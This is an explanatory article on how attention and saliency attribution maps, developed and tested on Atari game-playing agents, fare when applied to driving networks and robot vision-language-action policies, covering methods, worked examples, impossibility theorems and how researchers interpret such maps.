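# Do attention and saliency explanations tested on game-playing agents hold for vehicles and robots?

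## What attribution maps are and what makes one valid

An attribution map is an image overlay that scores each region of a picture by its supposed influence on a neural network's output. Many papers call this a "saliency map". When the network controls a game character, a car or a robot arm, people read the map as showing what drove the action, such as the ball, the lane line or the mug on the table. Each map applies to one policy (the trained function that turns an agent's observations into actions) at one moment.

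Attribution maps come from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed which pixels of a photograph most affected the score a network gave to a label. Two years later researchers were drawing such maps for agents that play Atari games, and games became a common place to test new versions. In 2026 the same kinds of map appear in papers on robot arms and walking robots, whose inputs and outputs differ a good deal from those of a game-playing agent.

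### Four kinds of agent

The game-playing agents in this literature mostly play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, in an emulator. The agent receives small frames and picks one action from a fixed list. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) used 57 games with between 3 and 18 actions each. Its network gives each action a Q-value, an estimate of the points still to come if the agent takes that action, and splits it into two parts. The value is how good the situation is regardless of the agent's next action, and the advantage is how much better or worse one action is than the policy's average. Other game agents output a probability for each action. The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) passes an 80-by-80 greyscale frame through four layers of image filters and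 a memory unit to produce one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A driving network does not choose from a fixed list of actions. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a small car in the Duckietown simulator. The network takes a 120-by-160 colour image and outputs two continuous numbers, forward velocity and steering angle. Other driving networks output a trajectory, a series of future positions that a separate controller follows.

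A household navigation agent gets an instruction such as "go past the sofa and stop at the kitchen door" and chooses its next move from what its camera has shown so far. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for the current move may lie in earlier views and belong to a different stage of the instruction. An attribution map of the latest image alone can miss that evidence.

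Many recent robot arms run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. *ActGaze* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the policy takes images from several cameras, the robot's state and a written instruction, and predicts a chunk of several future actions at once. In SmolVLA, as described in *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026), the chunk has 50 steps of seven numbers each: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. The policy therefore outputs 350 numbers, whereas the Atari agent chose one of at most 18 actions. Most of the methods below explain a single number, so whoever applies them has to choose which number to explain.

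### Maps from gradients

The oldest method measures how much an output would move if a pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues took the score S that a classifier gives to one label, computed its derivative with respect to every pixel of the image I in one backward pass through the network, and kept the size of the derivative, using the largest value over the colour channels c:

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

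Their motivating case was a linear score, S = w·I + b, where the weight on each pixel gives its importance. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that the derivative of this score is w for every image, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of an empty sky get the same map. Deep networks are not linear, and their maps do vary between images, but Fong and Vedaldi suspect that a remnant of this problem explains why gradient maps look so diffuse, with high scores in unremarkable parts of the image.

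Papers on game agents call these Jacobian maps, after the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. Wang and colleagues drew two of them for each frame of the driving game Enduro, one for the value and one for the advantage of the best action. On an open stretch of road, the value map highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map stayed almost blank until a car was immediately ahead. Both maps came from the same network and the same frame, but they differ because they explain different outputs.

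Choosing which output to explain takes more work with a VLA. *STAR* (2026), a paper on steering the internal representations of VLAs, averages the K action vectors the model predicts. It then holds the direction of that average fixed to reduce the prediction to one number, and takes the gradient of that number. Predicted movements in opposite directions cancel in the average, so the map explains little of either.

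Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps Aₖ, each of which responds to some visual pattern and preserves roughly where the pattern was. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the output y with respect to every cell of a feature map, averages over the Z cells to get one weight per map, adds the maps up with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

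αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the classifiers in the original paper. The output y can be anything that has a gradient, so the method is easy to apply to a car or a robot. Setting negative values to zero works for a label, because negative regions probably belong to other objects, but it works less well for a steering angle. If right is positive and left is negative, it deletes the regions that contribute to steering left.

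### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods alter the image and run the network again, so they need no access to its internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) has the simplest version, occlusion. A grey square slides across the image and the researcher records the output f at each position:

S = f(I) − f(I′)

where I′ is the image with the square in place. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the network's top label switched to "tennis ball". For a game agent, f is usually the Q-value of the chosen action.

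What replaces the hidden region, the fill-in, is a decision too. A grey square adds edges and a colour that the scene never had. Fong and Vedaldi compare three fill-ins: a constant colour, random noise, and a blurred copy of the image. Greydanus and colleagues chose blur for their Atari agents, on the reasoning that it makes the position of the ball uncertain without adding anything new. Their method blurs the whole frame I to get a copy A, takes a soft round mask M centred on pixel (i, j), and mixes the two, with ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication:

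I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

It then runs the policy on both frames and compares the complete vectors of logits u. The score is half the squared length of the change:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

They repeat this at every fifth pixel, or 256 positions on an 80-by-80 frame, and stretch the result back to full size. They change only the current frame, leaving the earlier frames and the agent's memory of them as they were.

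Hiding one spot at a time has a blind side. Suppose either of two lane lines is enough to keep a car's steering steady. Covering each line in turn changes nothing, and both score zero. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of regions. Their procedure draws a small grid of ones and zeros, with probability p of a one in each cell, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. After N such masks M₁ to M_N, the score of pixel λ is

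S(λ) ≈ (1 / pN) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

which is roughly the average output over the masks that left the pixel visible. Both lane lines now beat the background, because the output holds up whenever at least one of them is in view. The grids are small for a reason: masks that switch single pixels on and off can upset a network in ways that have nothing to do with the content of the picture, and there are far too many of them to sample well. LIME, a related method that Huber, Limmer and André (2021) describe in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, divides the image into patches by segmentation, deletes different sets of patches, and fits a simple model to the outputs. The weights of that model are the scores.

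*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that earlier rules for game agents mark too many features as important. In one chess position, removing the white queen lowers the Q-values of all moves about equally. The earlier rules mark the queen as important for the move the program chose, although it plays no part in the tactic. The paper's own rule, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), works with any fill-in, including the removal of a chess piece, and has three steps.

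It first turns the Q-values into probabilities with softmax and takes the drop in the probability of the chosen action â when the state s becomes the altered state s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Next it leaves the chosen action out, computes a softmax over the remaining actions before and after the change, and measures how far the two distributions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. It converts the divergence into a similarity:

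K = 1 / (1 + D)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

### An example with three actions

For example, a game agent whose outputs for left, right and stay are (2, 0, 0) goes left. Hiding the ball changes the outputs to (0, 0, 0), so the three actions tie. Hiding the score display lowers every output by one, to (1, −1, −1), so the agent still goes left.

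| Hidden region | Outputs | Probability of "left" | Blur score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | | |
| Ball | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Score display | (1, −1, −1) | 0.79 | 1.5 | 0 |

The blur score is half the sum of the squared changes, which gives ½(4 + 0 + 0) = 2 for the ball and ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 for the display, so the map shows two bright spots. For SARFA, hiding the ball lowers the probability of "left" by 0.45 and leaves the other two actions equal to each other, so D = 0, K = 1 and S = 0.62. Hiding the display doesn't change any of the three probabilities, because softmax cancels any amount that all outputs share, so Δp and the score are both zero.

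The blur score is arithmetically correct here. If the outputs are Q-values, a uniform fall means a lower estimate of the points to come, and the display did contribute to that estimate, much as in the Enduro value maps. If the outputs are logits, a uniform fall has no effect on behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because the maps came out sharper. For someone who wants to know why the agent went left, zero is the better score. This situation also arises in practice. In their benchmark of five methods on Atari, Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they inspected marked the in-game score, while the other methods regularly did.

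A third region shows what K adds. If hiding the opponent's paddle gives (2, 2, 0), "right" becomes as attractive as "left". The blur score is 2, the same as for the ball, and SARFA gives 0.45. With K fixed at 1, SARFA would have given 0.48, so the drop in probability almost entirely determines the score here, and the penalty for disturbing other actions is mild.

Anyone who reimplements SARFA should start from the original paper, because the appendix of the 2021 benchmark gives K as the divergence D itself instead of 1 / (1 + D). With that formula, the ball would score zero because its divergence is zero, and a region would count only if it disturbed the other actions, which is the reverse of what Puri and colleagues intended. This may only be a notation error.

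### Learned masks and attention weights

Instead of trying many masks, a program can search for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi set up the search in two ways, with a mask m that is 1 where the image stays and 0 where the fill-in replaces it. The deletion version looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the output collapse:

minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(I altered by m)

The preservation version looks for the smallest region that keeps the output high:

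minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f(I altered by m)

Here λ sets the price of a large region. The two can disagree on a perfectly well-behaved network. With the redundant lane lines above, a deletion mask has to cover both lines, while a preservation mask needs to keep only one. Shi and colleagues adapted the preservation idea to agents. They train a second network to produce the mask, with a loss that works for continuous actions such as steering:

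L = Σ ½‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁

where π is the policy, s the image and α again a price on size. The first term demands that the action stay the same on the masked image.

Searching for a mask can find quirks of the network instead of evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the search left the pole in the picture unchanged but added sharp artificial edges to the sky, and the network still failed to recognise the image. To counter this, they use smoother, lower-resolution masks and small random shifts.

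Attention weights are a different sort of thing. A transformer, the type of network inside a VLA, cuts the image into patches and lets each element of a layer draw information from the others. The receiving element has a vector q, each patch j has vectors kⱼ and vⱼ, and the weight on patch j is

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(q·kₗ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights sum to one, and the element receives Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ. To draw a map, a researcher colours each patch by its weight, after choosing a layer and usually averaging over several parallel sets of weights.

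That formula includes neither a change to the image nor an action. A patch with a large weight can still contribute almost nothing if its vector vⱼ is close to zero. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) accounts for this in two VLAs, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, by scoring the weighted vectors (after the layer's output projection) instead of the weights alone. These scores better reflect what enters the next computation, but they still don't measure the effect on the action.

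Attention is also the method whose use has changed most since the work on games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists it as the most recent of four kinds of saliency used on game agents, alongside Jacobian maps, perturbation maps and maps made by hiding whole detected objects. At the time, researchers had to build an attention module into an agent before training it, so Shi and colleagues ruled the approach out for agents that were already trained. A VLA has attention built in, so producing the map takes almost no extra work. *ActGaze* trains an additional output that assigns weights summing to one across the image patches from all cameras, and uses those weights to guide the policy.

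### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well a map reflects what actually influences the policy. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what a person would expect the agent to use. Petsiuk and colleagues explain why plausibility cannot stand in for faithfulness. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a map that highlights the grass is correct but looks wrong to a person, while a map that highlights the cow scores perfectly when compared with outlines drawn by people. A driving network might similarly rely on a nuisance region, a part of the image that should not matter to the task, such as a shadow that happened to fall along the lane in the training data. A map that misses the shadow because it favours neat, object-shaped regions would falsely reassure an engineer checking the network.

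Much of the early evidence on game agents concerns plausibility. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies may measure only how convincing a map looks, and they classify the comparison of SARFA's maps with pieces marked by chess experts as a measure of agreement with human reasoning. Evidence on faithfulness requires some independent way of knowing what the network uses. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels encoding an expert's move to the top of the frame, trained agents on those frames, and found that the maps highlighted the added pixels. This is good evidence for a strong, compact cue in a known place, but weaker evidence about a policy that combines many faint cues.

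Even faithfulness needs further specification, as the score display showed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method defines importance through assumptions, such as what "absent" means and what the method compares the image with. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is error, but some arises because the methods measure different things, and better engineering will not remove that part. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods, including all gradient methods, do not by themselves measure the causal effect of changing something in the world.

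A map is valid if applying a stated alteration to its high-scoring regions changes a stated output more than applying it to its low-scoring regions, and if the reader's question is about that output and that alteration. By this standard, the blur map in the example is invalid as an explanation of why the agent went left, but may be valid as an explanation of its expected points. An attention map has no stated output, so its validity is unknown until someone tests it against one.

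### What it means for a method to transfer

People who call a saliency method transferable from games to robots may mean only that it runs on the new agent and produces a picture. Gradient methods run on any network with a gradient, and RISE runs on anything that returns a number. SARFA needs a list of alternative actions, and an agent that outputs a steering angle or a chunk of 350 numbers does not supply one. A user can sort steering angles into bins and treat each bin as an action, but the number and width of the bins affect the map, and the Atari experiments provide no evidence about how to choose them.

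A stronger claim is that the method passes the same tests on the new agent. Common tests include the randomisation test, which checks that the map changes when random weights replace the trained ones, and insertion and deletion tests, which reveal or hide regions in order of their score and record how the output changes. A pass on Pong applies to the method in combination with a particular Pong agent, the fill-in used for hidden regions and the chosen output. At least two of these are different on a robot, so the tests must be repeated there.

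An engineer or accident investigator usually also wants the conclusions people draw from the maps to be true of the new agent. Greydanus and colleagues drew one such conclusion about Pong, where their map highlighted the agent's own paddle as the ball approached and very little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed winning routine against a predictable opponent and hardly needed to track the ball from frame to frame. That may well be true, but their method blurs only the current frame, and the agent has a memory, so the same map could come from an agent that follows the ball closely through earlier frames. They acknowledge that memory matters and treat their own look at it as preliminary. To settle the question, someone would have to change the game, for example by making the opponent behave differently, and watch what the agent does.

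The claim that a car braked because of a pedestrian can be tested directly with a scene intervention, which means removing the pedestrian from the simulator, rendering the street again and checking whether the car still brakes. A map can pass randomisation, insertion and deletion tests without showing whether the pedestrian caused the braking, because those tests change weights or pixels and don't remove the pedestrian from the scene.

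## Why a map that works in a game may fail on a car or robot

Attribution methods rely on the assumptions that one number captures the agent's decision, that covering a region removes the information in it, and that the network's output on the altered image is still meaningful. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for many Atari agents but much less so for cars and robots.

| | Typical Atari agent | Car or robot | Assumption at risk |
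|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One action from a short list | Continuous numbers for several future steps | One number captures the decision |
| Views | One screen | Several cameras, often overlapping | Covering a region removes its information |
| Memory | A few recent frames, sometimes a memory unit | Earlier views of places now out of sight | The same |
| Images | Flat colours, often on black | Natural images | The altered image makes sense to the network |
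| Encoder | Trained on the game alone | Pretrained on photographs and text | Positions inside the network match positions in the image |
| Consequences | An emulator can replay them | Hard or dangerous to replay | A changed output means a changed result |

The contrast is one of degree. The Pong agent described above also had a memory, and Atari agents also influence what they see next.

### More numbers to explain

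An Atari agent that takes its highest-scoring action usually does the same thing when its outputs change slightly. If hiding some background moves its outputs from (2, 0, 0) to (1.9, 0.1, 0), where the first number is the score for going left, it still goes left. A steering network outputs an angle, and almost any change to the image moves that angle slightly. Nearly every region therefore scores above zero, and someone has to decide how large a change counts.

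The choice of units can also change which object scores as most important. Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, analysed a robot's translations and rotations separately, because combining millimetres and degrees requires a choice of relative weight. Anyone who adds up squared changes over all outputs makes that choice, perhaps without noticing. Suppose that hiding a mug shifts the gripper by 10 millimetres and hiding the table edge turns it by 5 degrees. In millimetres and degrees, the scores are 100 and 25, so the mug scores higher. In metres and radians, they are 0.0001 and 0.0076, so the table edge scores 76 times as high as the mug. Rescaling each output by its spread in the training data removes the dependence on units, but a large score then means that the movement is large compared with those in the demonstrations, and such a movement may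 not matter for the task.

Outputs that cover several steps raise a similar problem. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a VLA that predicts 16 steps of eight numbers each, but the robot executes only the first eight steps before the model predicts again. Half of the 128 numbers never reach the motors, so a score computed over all of them can highlight a region that affects only discarded movements. For driving planners with six cameras, *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores regions by the distance between whole trajectories. With six future positions, a sideways shift of 10 centimetres at every position gives the same distance as a shift of 24 centimetres at the last position alone, although only the former changes the car's next position.

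### When squared change is enough

Squared change in the action does have a theoretical justification, provided the policy is a Gaussian of fixed variance. Suppose the policy draws its action a from a Gaussian with mean μ when a region is visible and mean μ′ when it is hidden, and the variance σ² is the same in every direction and in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies is the average log ratio of their densities p and p′, over actions drawn from the original policy:

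D = E[log p(a) − log p′(a)]

Both densities have the same normalising constant, which cancels:

D = (1 / 2σ²) · E[‖a − μ′‖² − ‖a − μ‖²]

With d outputs, the average squared distance from a to its own mean μ is dσ². The average squared distance from a to μ′ is dσ² + ‖μ − μ′‖², because the scatter around μ and the gap between the two means add up. Subtracting leaves

D = ‖μ − μ′‖² / 2σ²

Ranking the regions of an image by squared change in the mean action therefore gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues use this result to justify their Interventional Significance Score, which rates image regions by the squared change in a robot's action. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) also assume a fixed-variance Gaussian for continuous actions and explain its mean in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*.

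The assumption of fixed variance matters as much as the assumption of a Gaussian shape. A change of 0.1 in steering gives D = 0.5 when the standard deviation σ is 0.1, but D = 0.02 when σ is 0.5, so if σ varies between frames, equal colours in two frames do not mean equal influence. Hiding a region can also change σ. If covering a lane line leaves the average steering angle the same but doubles σ, the divergence is ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2, or about 0.32. The squared change in the mean is zero, so the map would not show that covering the lane line made the steering more erratic.

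### A policy with two good options

The approximation fails completely when a policy has two equally good options. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle that it can pass on either side. With the obstacle visible, the policy steers −0.5 or +0.5 with equal probability. With the obstacle hidden, it steers 0. The mean is 0 in both cases, so the obstacle scores zero even though it is the whole reason the car swerves.

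KL divergence detects it. If each option has a Gaussian spread of 0.1, the two barely overlap, so an action near +0.5 has half the density it would have if that were the only option. This contributes −ln 2 to the divergence, and the action's distance from the new mean contributes 0.5² / (2 × 0.1²) = 12.5, for a total of about 11.8. The Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the actions must move to turn one distribution into the other, is also suitable and is about 0.42 here.

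Researchers often compare single actions rather than means, which introduces another error. Many VLAs use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in a few steps. If each run starts from fresh noise, the action with the obstacle visible is +0.5 or −0.5 at random, depending on the side taken. Hiding the obstacle changes the action to 0, a squared change of 0.25. Hiding an irrelevant wall leaves the side random in both runs. The two actions differ half the time, with a squared change of 1, so the wall scores 0.5 on average and looks twice as important as the obstacle.

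Reusing the same noise for the original and the altered image should remove most of this error. *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* (2026), a paper on the starting noise, found that in three VLAs (π₀, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7) the same noise pushes the action in similar directions under different conditions, and that flipping the sign of the noise tends to reverse the push. A sensible procedure is to square the difference in actions for each noise sample and then average over many samples, because averaging the actions first would give zero again.

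Researchers disagree about how often robots face such a choice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes one dominant option, yet they apply it to π₀.₅, a flow-matching policy that can represent several. Recent measurements mostly support that assumption. Saied and colleagues sampled actions from two flow-matching policies at 300 fixed observations each. A single Gaussian fitted the movements of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 about as well as sampling error allows, and fitted those of GR00T N1.5 slightly less well. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian one lowered success on 50 simulated kitchen tasks only slightly, from 58.2% to 57.6% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and from 23.1% to 21.9% for GR00T N1.5. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) also detected little multimodality (several distinct good actions for one observation) in standard simulated benchmarks.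 *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared policies on 28 benchmarks and attributed the advantage of generative policies mainly to injected noise combined with supervised step-by-step computation.

One exception is an earlier policy, cited by Saied and colleagues, that was trained to output mixtures of Gaussians and had a single active option at only about 70% of steps in two benchmarks. They model binary commands, such as opening or closing a gripper, separately from their own Gaussian. A robot arm can also often reach the same point with quite different joint angles. In Saied and colleagues' results, the spread depended on the observation, and the fit got worse when they ignored correlations between outputs, so the results do not support a fixed variance that is equal in every direction.

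A single Gaussian is therefore a reasonable approximation for a robot arm at a typical moment in these benchmarks. It is least reliable when the arm could reasonably move in more than one distinct way, which is also when someone is likely to ask for an explanation. All of these measurements come from robot manipulation, so the approximation may not hold for cars.

A zero score for an obstacle can also be correct, if the policy ignores it. In an obstacle-avoidance task in *VFP* (2025), people demonstrated several paths, and a plain flow-matching policy learned their average, which was not a valid path. *SmoLSTM* (2026) warns of the same averaging in policies trained by ordinary regression. A car that has learned to steer 0 whether or not the obstacle is there gets the same blank map as the car that swerves left or right, so distinguishing them requires the full distribution of actions.

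Some methods do explain whole distributions. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) divides up the KL divergence between the prediction with all features known and the prediction with none known. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) goes further and makes each feature's contribution a random variable. The first method is awkward to apply to a flow-matching policy, which has no simple formula for the probability of an action, so distances computed from samples are easier to use. Theory written for robot policies is less developed. Beechey and colleagues give no worked example for continuous actions, and Zhang and colleagues leave a version for several options to future work.

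### Two cameras and one pedestrian

Suppose two cameras show the same pedestrian, each sends a signal of 1, and the braking command is the larger of the two. Hiding the pedestrian in either view alone leaves the command at max(0, 1) = 1, while hiding the pedestrian in both lowers it to 0. As with the two lane lines earlier, a map made by hiding one region at a time therefore shows no importance for the pedestrian in either image. If the signals are 1.00 and 0.99, a gradient map assigns all the importance to the first camera.

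Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by letting the features arrive one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, averaged over all orders of arrival. If the left view comes first it gets 1, and if it comes second it gets 0, so its value is ½, as is that of the right view. This is better than two zeros, but it hides a difference that matters for safety:

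| How the network combines the views | Change if one view is hidden | Change if both are hidden | Shapley value of each view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger signal | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Average signal | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Smaller signal | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The three cars have identical Shapley values, but with one camera blocked, the first still brakes fully, the second brakes at half strength, and the third does not brake at all.

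No other pair of scores would solve the problem. For the first car, the left view alone raises the command by 1, the right view alone raises it by 1, and both together also raise it by 1. Scores that add up correctly would have to satisfy L = 1, R = 1 and L + R = 1, but the errors in these three equations always sum to at least 1. Adding a third score of −1 for the pair removes the error. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version: for certain functions of overlapping groups of features, scores for single features have an unavoidable error, while scores for the right groups can have none. In the paper's calculations, the unavoidable error grew exponentially with the number of features.

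Finding the right groups of patches takes a lot of computing time. Three cameras with 16 by 16 patches each give 768 patches and 294,528 pairs. Zhang and colleagues needed 5.18 seconds for 100 altered inputs, so at that rate testing every pair would take over four hours for a single moment. It is more practical to start by covering whole objects in all views at once, although someone must guess which objects matter.

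Memory creates the same redundancy over time. The recurrent memory in *SmoLSTM*, for example, carries information forward from earlier images. As with the ball in Pong, a map of the latest image can't show whether a robot ignored a cup or remembers it. To find out, a tester would have to cover the cup in the earlier images too and rerun the memory from the start.

### Altered images and pretrained encoders

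Breakout has a black background, so painting over the ball in black gives a frame that the game could have drawn. In a street photograph, a black rectangle is a strange new object. The car may react to the rectangle instead of to the loss of what it covers, and the map will mark the hidden region as important either way.

Pixel edits can also be a problem in games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* points out that the usual edits change an Atari image without changing the state of the game, and that the network's behaviour on such images may not be well defined. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern by defining attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of alterations and the model was trained to handle inputs altered in that way. The definition was written for language models, but it applies equally well to networks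 that use camera images. By this standard, maps made with black patches are not faithful for a driving network that wasn't trained on images with such patches.

Realistic fill-ins avoid strange objects, but they still have to be chosen somehow, a question Beechey and colleagues discuss in detail. If the hidden part is drawn from other scenes regardless of what remains visible, two overlapping cameras can show a pedestrian in one view and not in the other, which is physically impossible. If it is drawn only from scenes that match the visible part, the fill-in for the left view will contain the pedestrian because the right view does. Hiding one view then changes nothing for any of the three cars above, including the one that needs both cameras to brake.

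Their own example shows how far the answers can differ. A car at a junction sees a sign with a direction and a distance, and turns right. If its network reads only the direction and guesses when the direction is hidden, the direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the distance gets 0, which reflects what the network reads. Filling in the hidden part from matching signs instead gives each part 0.25, because on this route either part reveals the other. Those values reflect the information the sign carries.

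Pretrained encoders, which Atari networks don't have, make both problems harder. Zhang and colleagues' π₀.₅ policy combines a vision encoder and a language model that other developers had already trained, and Zhang's team fine-tuned it for only 1,000 steps. Its reaction to a blurred or blacked-out patch may therefore depend more on the earlier training than on the robot's task.

The encoder also mixes information between positions. After several attention layers, the vector at the mug's position may describe its surroundings, and neighbouring vectors may describe the mug. Zhang and colleagues define their score as if they replaced these vectors one at a time, and they argue that objects stay spatially separate at that level, but their algorithm blurs the pixels before they reach the encoder. The two procedures can give different maps because blurring the pixels removes the mug from everything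 computed later, while replacing one vector leaves any information about the mug in neighbouring vectors, much as the pedestrian remains in the second camera's image.

### Actions that change what comes next

An agent's action affects its next observation, so a score for one action may explain little about the result. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a junction where a sign determines which way a car turns. Both routes are equally long, so the sign contributes nothing to the car's expected reward there. At the next junction, a wrong turn ends the trip, so the sign affects both the turn and the expected reward.

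The opposite error is probably more dangerous for a vehicle. Suppose a shadow shifts a car's heading by one degree. The shift looks negligible on a saliency map, but if nothing corrects it, a car at 15 metres per second is half a metre off line after two seconds. Whether the policy corrects the error depends on the images it sees next, and an open-loop test on recorded images, such as the one Yang and colleagues ran, never produces those images. An Atari emulator can restore a saved state and play the game to the end both with and without the change. A driving simulator can do the same to the extent that its images and traffic are realistic, but a real street can't be reset this way.

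### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that popular methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at some common questions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the network adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The standard versions of SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from the baseline to the image, have both properties.

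The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary within a range around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside that range. The second is that the set of possible networks includes ones that combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do.

A one-pixel example shows why the scores fail. Suppose the pixel has brightness 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0, regardless of the outputs in between. Network A outputs 0.3 at every brightness. Network B outputs 0.3 at brightness 0, falls steadily to 0 at brightness 0.7, and then rises again, passing 0.3 at brightness 0.8. The pixel therefore scores zero in both networks, even though darkening it by 0.1 leaves A's output unchanged and reduces B's from 0.3 to 0.

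Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every score and every local behaviour. If a tester uses the scores to decide whether a network is sensitive to a feature, then in the worst case the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The worst case may be rare in trained networks, so they also ran experiments. On three image datasets, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and LIME all performed close to random guessing. Those experiments treated single pixels as features, and a single pixel usually matters little, so the results are weaker evidence about maps of whole objects.

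The theorem does not cover plain gradients, Grad-CAM, RISE, SARFA or attention weights, because they are not complete in the sense it requires. Their exclusion is not evidence that they are more reliable. An Atari network satisfies the theorem's assumptions as easily as a driving network does, so the theorem gives no reason to trust explanations more in games.

Two results from 2026 come closer to showing how games differ from vehicles and robots. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no importance ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Their theorem is about overall importance across retrained models, and their tests mainly use tabular data, but two cameras with overlapping views are also strongly correlated. One release of a driving network might rely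 mostly on the left camera and the next, equally good, mostly on the right. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that when an AI performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable and completely faithful. Pong might be simple enough to escape this limit, but a city street presumably is not. The proof covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't establish how good a partial explanation can be.

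All of this leaves room for tests aimed at one stated question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes they recommend running the network many times on altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L times the feature. With n random trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

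1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five trials give 92%. The number of trials needed rises quickly with the number of features that vary independently. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs, or about 17 minutes at the speed of Zhang and colleagues' VLA. The number also rises with L, which is rarely known for a large network. At L = 100, a single feature needs about 575 trials for 90%, and testing ten would be impractical. A narrow question needs fewer trials, because a shadow whose pixels all darken together counts as one feature, however many pixels it covers.

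## How researchers and users read the maps

An attribution map only scores regions. To turn it into an explanation, someone has to look at the high-scoring regions, watch what the agent does, and supply a reason that connects the two. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* surveyed how researchers had done this for game agents by 2019 and how often they checked their reasons.

### Forty-six claims from eleven papers

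The survey covered 90 papers that cite the original work on four kinds of map. In 11 of these papers, researchers used maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, they took the high-scoring regions to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the agent's behaviour, usually by inferring from the map what the agent must have learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

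| | Jacobian maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| Claims that explain behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
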